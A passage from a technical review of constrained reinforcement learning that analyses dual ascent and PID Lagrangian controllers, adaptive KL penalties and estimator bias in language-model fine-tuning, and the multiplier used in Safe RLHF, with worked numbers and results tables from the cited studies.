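The effect of the leak is easy to see in the earlier example with a reward of 2x, a cost of x and a limit of 1, where dual ascent oscillates forever. With a multiplier rate of α, the leak changes the equation of motion to

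x″ + ατx′ + α(x − 1 − 2τ) = 0

The leak adds friction of ατ, but it also makes the cost settle at 1 + 2τ, above the limit. With α = 4 and τ = 0.1, each swing is about half as large as the one before, and the cost settles at 1.2. A proportional term adds friction without changing where the cost settles. The leak's advantage is that Müller and colleagues could prove convergence with it by making τ smaller as the planned number of episodes grows.

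The guarantee is weak in practice. Strong regret over K episodes grows at most in proportion to K^0.93, so the bound on the average violation falls as K^−0.07, and halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Methods that solve the CMDP by linear programming have strong regret of about K^0.5, so halving their bound takes four times as many episodes, but they are harder to scale to large problems. Müller and colleagues believe a better analysis could tighten the K^0.93 bound.

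They also simulated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where reward and cost conflicted. The standard algorithm kept violating the limit throughout the run, while the regularised algorithm's oscillations died out. The standard algorithm did better on weak regret, however, so the ranking depended on the measure. They tuned both algorithms' settings by hand because the theorem's settings needed too many episodes to show a benefit.

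Müller and colleagues found that a larger learning rate made the standard algorithm oscillate faster but did not make the swings smaller. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, found smaller swings when they raised K_I. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues use one step size for both the policy and the multiplier. Raising it speeds up both, whereas raising K_I speeds up only the multiplier.

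If strong regret is sublinear, the share of policies that exceed the limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks towards zero, though some policies may still be unsafe. Developers can make most policies comply fully by training with a slightly stricter limit than the one they need. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep every policy safe in an unknown environment, because an agent can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it. Even with zero strong regret, individual episodes could exceed the limit, because J_C is an average over possible episodes.

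### What a limit on the average leaves open

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, measured how costs vary between episodes. In their version of a Safety Gym task, a simulated car starts at a random position and drives to a goal near a hazard area. The car incurs a cost for every step in the hazard area, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. The table gives costs per episode, from data collected during training.

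| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Dual ascent | 16.7 | 51 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID | 13.7 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

PID cut the mean cost by almost a third relative to the unconstrained agent, but the 99th percentile of its cost was higher. The mean can fall because fewer episodes cross the hazard, even if the remaining crossings are as long as before. From some starting positions, the direct route to the goal probably crosses the hazard, and a policy under a limit on average cost can keep taking that route if it incurs little cost from other positions. Sootla and colleagues observed this pattern in another task, balancing a double pendulum, where agents prioritized reward from some starting positions and safety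 from others.

This test was not demanding, because Sootla and colleagues set the limit at the unconstrained agent's average cost, about 20 here. An agent that ignored costs would have come close to meeting it. PID met the limit, but the limit did not apply to the tail of the cost distribution. A stricter limit would have forced the car to cross the hazard less often, although rare bad episodes could still have occurred.

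The tail also matters more in some tasks than in others. When a robot arm had to reach a target near an unsafe region, with a cost limit of 10, PID had a mean cost of 5.7 and a 99th percentile of 10.9. Costs varied little between episodes, so controlling the average nearly controlled the worst case too.

Sauté gives each episode a budget equal to the cost limit and includes the remaining budget in the agent's observations. The environment deducts each cost from the budget, and once the budget runs out, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of the usual reward. A car that has used 15 of its 20 units can therefore drive more carefully than one that has used none, whereas a policy that cannot see its past costs would treat the two cases alike.

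Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy avoids it, that policy stays within budget with probability one. Training needs a finite penalty, which leaves some violations. In the table, at least 99% of Sauté's episodes had no cost, so its mean of 0.22 must come from at most 1% of episodes. Those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22, which is over the budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training. It makes the constraint apply to each episode, but the agent still has to learn to meet it.

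### Dual ascent and PID on the same tasks

Spoor and colleagues provide the main independent comparison of dual ascent and PID, using four navigation tasks with a simple robot and a cost limit of 25. Best return is the highest return reached during training while the cost was within the limit. The violation rate is the percentage of time steps over the limit after the cost first reached it. Both are based on six runs with different random seeds.

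| Task | Best return, dual ascent | Best return, PID | Violation rate, dual ascent | Violation rate, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | none | 47.3% | none |
| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PID had far fewer violations than dual ascent on Circle and Push, slightly more on Button, and no result on Goal, where its cost never came down to the limit. The violation rate excludes the period before the cost first reaches the limit, so a run that violates the limit throughout gets no score. PID's average over the other three tasks is 15%, against 34% for dual ascent over all four, but this comparison makes PID look much safer by omitting its worst result.

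A controller that holds a noisy cost exactly at its limit would have a violation rate of about 50%, so dual ascent's rates of 45% and 47% do not by themselves indicate poor control. A rate of 2% means that the cost stayed mostly below the limit. On Push, PID achieved this without losing return. The table does not include the size of the violations, so readers cannot tell harmless noise around the limit from large oscillations.

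Comparing methods by their best returns may also favour dual ascent, whose multiplier fluctuated more. Each best return comes from the most favourable moment in a noisy training run, and larger fluctuations give a method more chances of a high peak.

PID had a higher best return than dual ascent on Circle and Push, and a lower one on Button. Of the two, only dual ascent reached the limit on Goal. Four similar navigation tasks are too few to rank the methods.

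### Return-cost frontiers

When one method earns more return but also violates the constraint more, it is hard to tell which method is better from one return and one cost for each, so Spoor and colleagues plot return against cost. Each fixed weight produces one point, and a series of weights traces a curve from risky policies to cautious ones. The frontier consists of the points that no other point beats on both measures. Training dual ascent with a series of cost limits gives a second curve, for which Spoor and colleagues used six limits from 10 to 200. Where one curve lies above the other, that method earns more return at the same cost.

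The relation between return and cost was almost a straight line in all four tasks. Spoor and colleagues treat this as a limitation because conflicting goals normally give a curve with diminishing returns. They do not know whether the straight line comes from how the tasks define reward and cost.

A straight line would make fixed weights especially hard to use. Its slope is the same everywhere, so at one weight all the policies on it score the same, as in the earlier example of a cautious and a reckless policy. This may partly explain why return and cost were so sensitive to the weight in these experiments. A controller can in principle stop at any point on the line, because it responds to the cost and does not need the weight to single out one policy.

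These plots use only the last 5% of training, so they show a method's final behavior but not its earlier violations. Stooke and colleagues drew a similar plot, but with the violation summed over the whole run on the horizontal axis. A method can do well on one plot and badly on the other. For example, dual ascent with a slow multiplier may end with a good policy after a long period over the limit.

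### How far the PID comparison reaches

Spoor and colleagues tested PID with one set of gains, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. With these gains, if the cost is 50 and the limit is 25, the proportional term adds only 0.0025 to λ, and the moving average in the code spreads that over many updates. The nonzero fixed weights they tried ranged from 0.01 to 8, so the proportional term was negligible and the controller was in effect a slow version of dual ascent.

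The integral term was slow too. With an excess of 25, it adds 0.0025 to λ per update. On the Goal task, Spoor and colleagues concentrated their fixed weights between 4 and 7.5, presumably because the best value lay there. λ started near zero, so at this rate it would need 2,000 updates to reach 5, or 40 million steps at 20,000 steps per update. This may well be why PID never reached the limit on that task.

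How much faster dual ascent was depends on the optimiser that updates the multiplier λ. In the documentation of OmniSafe, the library used for these experiments, λ changes by the step size times the excess cost, but the code instead passes the excess to an optimiser that the user selects by name. Spoor and colleagues list a step size of 0.035 but no optimiser. With plain gradient steps, an excess of 25 would raise λ by 0.875 per update, 350 times as much as PID's integral term. With Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, a steady excess would raise λ by about 0.035 per update, 14 times as much as the integral term.

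In these tests, the analysis of dual ascent as an integral controller applies only loosely if Adam updates λ. A steady excess of 250 then raises λ no faster than a steady excess of 25, so λ is no longer a running sum of errors. Adam also includes momentum, which does not cure oscillations.

Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main experiments, which are 2,500 and 10,000 times as large as those of Spoor and colleagues. These ratios are valid only if both controllers received costs in the same units. OmniSafe's PID code subtracts the limit from the average episode cost without rescaling either. If the 2020 implementation by Stooke and colleagues divided costs by ten first, the adjusted ratios would be 250 and 1,000.

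The ratio of K_P to K_I avoids this problem because it does not depend on the units of cost. In their reward-scaling test, Stooke and colleagues set K_P to 100 times K_I, whereas Spoor and colleagues set the two equal, which leaves very little damping. The experiments by Spoor and colleagues therefore did not test the damping that Stooke and colleagues reported in 2020. A slow integral controller would produce the smoother multiplier that Spoor and colleagues saw under PID on its own.

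Their results show that developers cannot expect one set of gains to work on every task, as Spoor and colleagues also conclude. OmniSafe's user guide, *Lagrangian Methods*, similarly warns that in dual ascent, a high starting value or learning rate for λ may lower the reward, and a low one may lead to violations.

### When violations in training do harm

Spoor and colleagues question whether reducing violations during training should be the main goal. Lagrangian methods approach the limit over time and were not designed to enforce it at every step. If only the deployed policy matters, a developer can let the agent explore recklessly, save many versions of the policy and deploy the best one that meets the limit.

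Stooke and colleagues argue that a safe agent must avoid hazards throughout learning. Their ideal is to maximise the latest policy's reward while keeping every policy so far within the constraint limit. They relax this for practical use because people often accept some violations in exchange for reward.

The disagreement is mostly about where training takes place. In a simulator, a collision damages nothing, and all the experiments in this section ran in simulation. A robot that learns on real hardware, or a vehicle that keeps learning on the road, can break itself or hurt someone. For such cases, Müller and colleagues point out that driving very safely in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

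Cancellation is sometimes appropriate, however. Stooke and colleagues give wear on a robot's parts as an example of something worth limiting. If each hard contact wears a gearbox down by the same amount, the gearbox's condition depends on the total number of hard contacts, so a week with few of them offsets a week with many. The average over training is then a reasonable measure. For injuries or crashes, the summed violation is better, and if a single bad episode could be catastrophic, developers need to look at the worst episodes in the tail of the distribution.

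Violations can also matter indirectly when training is entirely simulated. If the cost is still oscillating at the end, whether the last policy is safe depends on when training stops. Choosing the best saved policy avoids this but introduces a bias. When cost estimates are noisy, some policies appear to meet the limit only by luck, and their true costs tend to be higher than measured. Developers should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes, using more episodes to detect rarer dangers. If 1% of episodes are dangerous, a test of 100 episodes has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them, and it takes about 300 episodes to reduce that chance to 5%.

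## Adaptive KL penalties in language-model fine-tuning

The first feedback controllers in language-model fine-tuning regulated the KL divergence from the reference model. They raised the KL coefficient β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below. Several software libraries adopted one such controller from 2019, but they now default to a fixed coefficient or no penalty.

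### Two different KL penalties

A KL penalty can limit the size of a single update by penalizing divergence from the previous policy, which generated the current batch of data. Or it can limit the total drift since training began by penalizing divergence from a fixed reference model. A model that changes only slightly at each of 1,000 updates can still end up far from the reference. Hugging Face's widely used training library, TRL, logs both quantities, and its guide, *PPO Trainer*, notes that they differ.

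Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, used an adaptive penalty on the size of updates. After each update, the algorithm measures the divergence d from the previous policy and compares it with a target:

- If d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If d is above the target times 1.5, double β.

Otherwise β stays the same. An earlier algorithm used a hard limit on d because no single β suited every problem, or even every stage of one problem. Schulman and colleagues report that the factors 1.5 and 2 and the starting value of β mattered little, because β adjusts quickly.

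The adjustments to β are coarse, however. For small updates, the divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, and the distance that maximizes the penalized objective is inversely proportional to β. Doubling β therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter, but the range of divergences that leaves β unchanged spans only a factor of 2.25. A divergence of twice the target can drop to half the target, which halves β and brings the divergence back to twice the target. In practice, PPO takes only a few gradient steps per batch and does not reach the maximizing distance, so the divergence responds less strongly to β. Schulman and colleagues rarely saw divergences far from the target.

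"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping, an adaptive KL penalty and fixed KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping scored between 0.70 and 0.82, the adaptive penalty between 0.68 and 0.74, and fixed penalties between 0.62 and 0.72. The adaptive rule was barely better than a well-chosen fixed β, and clipping became the standard form of PPO.

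Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient is set separately for each sample and jumps at the edge of the permitted range. The two versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five robot benchmarks. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

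### The 2019 controller

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, penalised drift from a fixed reference model. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

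eₜ = clip((KLₜ − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ(1 + 0.1eₜ)

The clip function limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2, so β changes by at most 2% per update.

| KL divergence | Change in β per update | Updates to double or halve β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the target | +2% | 35 |
| Twice the target | +2% | 35 |
| 10% above the target | +1% | 70 |
| On target | none | – |
| Half the target | −2% | 34 |

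Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space proportional controller", but only the change in β is proportional to the error. Taking logarithms gives, to a close approximation,

log βₜ = log β₀ + 0.1(e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁)

The rule makes log β a running sum of errors, so it is an integral controller with a limit on how fast log β can change. A proportional controller would set log β from the present error alone. The rule in *PowerGenie* (2026), which designs electronic circuits with a language model, is also an integral controller. It multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)), where α sets how fast β changes, so log β adds up the errors exactly. That paper, too, describes its rule as proportional control.

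Like dual ascent, the 2019 rule tends to overshoot. Training starts with the model identical to the reference, so the divergence is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the divergence takes 50 updates to reach its target, β drops to 36% of its starting value. If the starting value was about right, the penalty is far too weak when the model crosses the target, and β needs another 51 updates to recover, even at the maximum increase of 2% per update.

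The change needed in β depends on the reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. If the scores are also normally distributed, the best policy for a given β has a divergence of 1/(2β²) nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The target of 8 nats that they used in one test then requires β = 0.25. Halving the divergence requires raising β by 41%, which takes about 18 updates at the maximum rate, plus the time the model needs to respond. A run had about 1,950 updates (two million responses in batches of 1,024), so the limit on how fast β could change left plenty of time to correct it.

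### A target, not a ceiling

The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below its target. Suppose the target is 6 nats and a run would settle at 3 with its starting β. The controller lowers β until the divergence reaches 6, even if 3 nats would have been enough to learn the task. The documentation of PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* describes this behaviour, explaining that a low divergence relaxes the penalty and allows the model to stray further.

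Dual ascent stops λ at zero, so a cost limit has no effect once the agent is well within it. β, however, shrinks by a percentage at each update and never reaches zero, so log β has no lower bound. After 200 updates with the KL divergence well below its target, β is less than 2% of its starting value and needs just over 200 updates to return to that value. The PID Lagrangian method prevents this windup by clipping its integral at zero.

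Correcting the divergence both when it is above the target and when it is below suits the original purpose, because runs are easier to compare if they all end at the same divergence. A developer who only wants to cap the divergence can stop β from falling below its starting value, so that the divergence can stay below the target for the rest of the run.

How strict a target is also depends on response length. In the test with a target of 8 nats, the model wrote 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, so the target allowed an average drift of a third of a nat per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the same target allows only 0.008 nats per token. If responses grow longer during training, a fixed target for the whole response allows less drift per token, while a fixed target per token allows more drift in total.

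### Copies in software libraries

The library RL4LMs reproduces the 2019 formula literally, with a gain of 0.1. Other copies replace the gain with n/H, where n is the number of divergence readings in the batch and H is a setting called the horizon. PyTorch uses

β ← β(1 + e·n/H)

With a horizon of 10,000 and one reading for each of 1,024 responses, the gain is 0.102, almost exactly the original value. The gain is smaller for smaller batches, so the maximum change in the penalty coefficient per response stays the same.

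Version 0.11.4 of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* turned this controller on by default, with a starting β of 0.2, a KL target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 128. With these settings, β can change by at most 0.26% per update and takes about 271 updates to double, or roughly 35,000 responses, as in the original experiments. A run of only 100 updates can change β by at most 29%, so it may end far from its KL target.

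TRL no longer includes this controller. Lambert notes in course slides that the developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. The current PPO trainer, which Hugging Face now labels experimental, has a fixed coefficient of 0.05 and no adaptive option.

### Noisy and biased measurements

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training libraries estimate it from samples. Let r be the probability of a sampled response under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. Two common estimates are

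K1 = −log r, and K3 = r − 1 − log r

Libraries usually apply the K1 and K3 estimators of KL divergence to each token and add up the results. Both give the right divergence on average. K1 is negative whenever the reference model gives the sample a higher probability than the trained model does, so a small batch can produce a negative estimate even though KL divergence is never negative. K3 is never negative, but *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that its variance isn't always lower than K1's and can be unbounded.

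Rare samples can mislead a controller that uses the K3 estimator of KL divergence. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the trained model gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. The true divergence is 0.10. K3 averages values of 0.005 for each common response and 94 for each rare one. A batch of 128 responses from the trained model has an 88% chance of containing no rare response, in which case the estimate is 0.005. Otherwise, it is at least 0.74.

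If the target is 0.10, the model is exactly on target, but the 2019 controller would lower β by 2% in 88% of batches and raise it by 2% in the others. If the model stayed the same, β would fall by almost 80% in 100 updates. This happens because the controller clips the error, so a reading seven times the target raises β no more than one 20% above it. With K1, the reading would be 0.104 in most batches, and β would barely move.

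Amini and colleagues propose a less noisy estimate, which uses the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, instead of only the sampled token. They prove that this estimate is correct on average and that its variance is never higher than K1's. It needs no extra computation, because the models already output the full distributions. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews, the estimates were more stable. Applying the same idea to the penalty's gradient made repeated runs more consistent, and the resulting models were more often among those with the best reward for their divergence.

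Sampling settings can add bias that larger batches do not remove. K1 is correct only if the responses come from the same distribution whose probabilities enter the formula. Top-k sampling picks only from the k most probable tokens. As the forum post *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* explains, the model can spread its probability over more tokens, so that the top k are less probable than under the reference model but still get picked. The estimate then turns negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that this bonus may be easier for a model to obtain than the real reward, and it recommends sampling from the full distribution. The forum post *Unstable PPO training* reports a reading of about −5,530. Because such a reading is far below the target, an adaptive controller would weaken the penalty further.

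### When β does not control the divergence

Training uses a KL estimate to measure the model's drift from the reference and to compute the gradient that pulls it back. An estimate that measures drift correctly can still give the wrong gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating K1 gives a gradient of zero on average. This is because the model's probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average gradient of the log-probabilities of its own samples zero.

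Adding K1 directly to the training loss therefore adds noise without restraining the model, whatever the value of β. An adaptive controller would make this worse, because it would keep raising β by 2% per update while the divergence stayed above its target, amplifying the noise without reducing the drift. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations with fixed coefficients. They trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

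| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the reward also gave better models than putting K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests outside its training data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Because the larger gain was in science for Qwen but in mathematics for Llama, it is unclear whether the choice matters more for familiar or unfamiliar tasks.

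The popular algorithm GRPO uses the K3 estimator in its loss. Shah and colleagues explain the stability of this choice by showing that, for each token, it minimises the KL divergence with the two models swapped. An adaptive controller that measured the usual KL divergence would then be adjusting a penalty on a different quantity.

Another option is K2, which is half the square of log r. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the estimates on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of a response at once. With K1, the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably, whereas K2 stayed stable. *Config Explanation*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, describes settings that report K1 or K3 but take the gradient from K2.

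### Fixed coefficients and training without a penalty

Developers now train many models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. They often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others for the same prompt. Most current default settings for this training include no KL penalty.

| Library and algorithm | Adaptive controller | Default penalty |
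|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.11.4, PPO | On | Starts at 0.2, with a target of 6 |
| TRL now, PPO | Removed | Fixed at 0.05 |
| TRL now, GRPO | None | None |
| verl | Optional | None |

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* sets β = 0 by default, citing several recent studies that found the KL penalty unnecessary, and describes leaving it out as common practice. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives the same setting for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four studies from 2025 that report better performance without KL regularisation. Shah and colleagues found that smaller coefficients gave better results within the range they tested.

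Some developers keep a small, fixed KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001, according to Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's parameter notes. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current value in the open-instruct training code.

One reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty was that a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. A program that checks a final answer against the known solution does not have this weakness, so there is less reason to keep the language model close to its starting point. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because the software no longer has to load the reference model.

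But TRL's defaults also remove other safeguards against drift. TRL makes one update per batch by default, so clipping has no effect because the policy has not moved from the one that generated the data. With β = 0, the learning rate and the length of training largely determine how far the model drifts. By default, TRL also doesn't log the divergence from the reference, so a developer who relies on these settings will not see the drift.

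A penalty can still help in asynchronous training, where the model keeps updating while other machines generate training responses with older versions of it. Shah and colleagues tested this with delay settings of 5, 10 and 20 and a coefficient of 0.005. Some runs were unstable without a penalty, but training stayed stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

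### Newer ways to set the coefficient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The coefficient β still controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair.

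For each pair of responses, ε-DPO estimates how clearly the model would separate them if β were slightly lower or higher. Training extra models for this would take a lot of compute, so ε-DPO approximates their outputs by combining those of the current model and the reference model. If a lower β separates the pair better and a higher one separates it worse, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If the opposite holds, it gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

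The common β therefore rises or falls by roughly ε times the difference between the share of pairs that favour a higher value and the share that favour a lower one. This is again a running sum, but ε-DPO has no target for the divergence. Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO does better on chatbot benchmarks than most other variants of DPO, including one that adjusts β for whole batches and one that periodically updates the reference model. In a test on dialogue, ε-DPO also performed better for the same divergence than the variant that updates the reference model.

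Other recent methods also replace the fixed target with something else:

- *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) learns the coefficient that gives the most reward per unit of statistical difference from the reference model. With Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, it achieved a competitive balance between learning new tasks and retaining old ones.
- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student model on the changes that reinforcement learning made to a teacher. The scale of this signal depends on the teacher's reward and KL coefficient, which the student's developers cannot recover from the finished teacher. The method therefore adjusts the student's coefficient according to the sign of the average signal.
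- *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) has the reference model make minimal corrections to the trained model's responses and uses the corrected responses as the reference. The constraint tightens when responses get worse and loosens when they improve. In dialogue and programming tests, models earned substantially higher rewards and training stayed stable, even far from the original model.

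*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a visual reasoning model, keeps a conventional target but adds more terms to the controller. It holds the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token by updating

β ← β(1 + K_P e + K_I I + K_D Δe)

where e is the distance from a target of 0.15, I is the accumulated error and Δe is the latest change in e. The gains are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10.

Because the rule multiplies the previous β, log β is the running sum of all three terms. The changes in e sum to the current error, so the "derivative" term acts as proportional control. The "proportional" term acts as integral control, and the "integral" term integrates the error twice. At a divergence of 0.20, the K_P term raises β by 1.5% per update. After 20 updates at that level, the K_I term adds another 5% per update, so it soon dominates and can add considerable lag.

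The paper reports faster settling and less overshoot than with proportional updates alone. These "proportional updates" are integral control of log β, so the result fits the robot experiments in which a true proportional term reduced overshoot. The developers chose gains that kept overshoot below 10% in their own checks and advise retuning them for models of other sizes.

Some software uses the measured divergence to control the policy's entropy instead of β. MaxEnt-GRPO's *Source code for maxent_grpo.config.grpo* includes options that scale an entropy bonus according to the divergence and switch the bonus off when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

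## Lagrange multipliers on learned harm scores in language models

Training software can compute a KL divergence from the models' own probabilities, but harm has no formula, so developers who want to limit harmful responses must first build a way to measure harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on human judgements of harm and used its score as the cost in a constrained optimization problem. They knew of no earlier work that combined safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, and later methods often start from their formulation.

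### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, a labeller compares two responses and picks the better one overall. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer, so the labeller must weigh helpfulness against safety to pick one.

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then rank the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

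Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the harmlessness comparisons, which limits the precision of any cost model trained on these labels.

### A cost model and a limit on its average

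The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R, and the harmlessness labels train the cost model C. The cost model's training loss has two parts. The first gives the more harmful response in each pair a higher score. The second uses the safe and unsafe labels, and treats the probability that a response is unsafe as

σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that a labeller would call the response unsafe, a cost of 3 means about 95%, and a cost of −3 means about 5%. With rankings alone, only differences between scores would be meaningful, so there would be no natural place to set a limit.

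Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average over prompts and responses instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

PPO then trains the language model on (R − λC)/(1 + λ), dividing by 1 + λ as Stooke and colleagues did for robots. Half of the KL penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, so its weight after the division is β/2 for every λ.

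### How λ moves in Safe RLHF

Training keeps a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, J_C, and updates the logarithm of λ:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_C − d)

The logarithm keeps λ positive. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²(J_C − d), so this is integral control with a gain that depends on λ itself. At α = 0.04, the gain is 0.04 when λ is 1, but only 0.0004 when λ is 0.1. Put differently, 1/λ is approximately a running sum of errors:

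1/λₖ ≈ 1/λ₀ − α(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

This sum has no floor, so windup can occur during long safe periods. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the cost stays 5 below its limit for 100 updates. 1/λ then rises to about 21, and λ falls to about 0.05. If the cost jumps to 5 above the limit, λ needs roughly another 100 updates to get back to 1. Under plain dual ascent with a gain of 0.04, λ would have stopped at zero and returned to 1 in five updates.

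The published curve of λ covers the first training round, which started from λ = 1. The multiplier responded to the moving average of the cost and was smaller once the model met the limit, which shifted training back towards helpfulness. Dai and colleagues say this protects against pursuing harmlessness too far, but they do not measure overshoot.

### Three rounds of training

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each round, they collected labels on the current model's responses, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model to find new prompts that produced harmful answers.

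| Round | Starting λ | α | Cost limit | Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | −3 | 85% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | −3 | 86% |

The share of responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score derived from pairwise wins, was 364 points above Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points above for harmlessness. These gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. A model that only refused more often would have gained in harmlessness but lost in helpfulness.

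These gains cannot be credited to the controller alone, because every round also introduced new prompts, labels, reward models and cost models. Dai and colleagues ran two comparisons on first-round data to test the labels and the cost model. In one, they trained the model on a single overall preference, and in the other, they used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost. Both changes made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less. They also tested the adjustable λ by comparing it with fixed weights.

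### The comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, the gap should be smaller. With a KL penalty, each λ has exactly one best distribution over responses, so a fixed weight equal to the controller's final λ should lead to the same model. The gap may arise because the best weight lies between the values tested, or because λ's path during training matters. The printed formula for the fixed-weight runs also lacks the division by 1 + ν. If the runs followed that formula, their KL penalty was relatively weaker than Safe RLHF's at high weights. At a weight of 10, Safe RLHF's penalty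 would be 5.5 times as strong relative to R − 10C.

The experiment is good evidence that a fixed weight is hard to choose, since a weight that was too low and one that was too high differed by a factor of ten, even with the same labels and models. It is weaker evidence that an adjustable weight beats a well-chosen fixed one.

### What differs from a simulated robot

A language model starts with most of its abilities, whereas a robot in Safety Gym starts with no skills and exceeds its cost limit as it learns to earn reward. Alpaca-7B's costs were split about evenly around zero, so the first round of Safe RLHF probably began close to its limit. There was less need for λ to rise from zero while violations accumulated.

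The KL penalty also makes the cost respond smoothly to λ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that for the best distribution at each λ, the average cost falls at the rate

Var(C)/β

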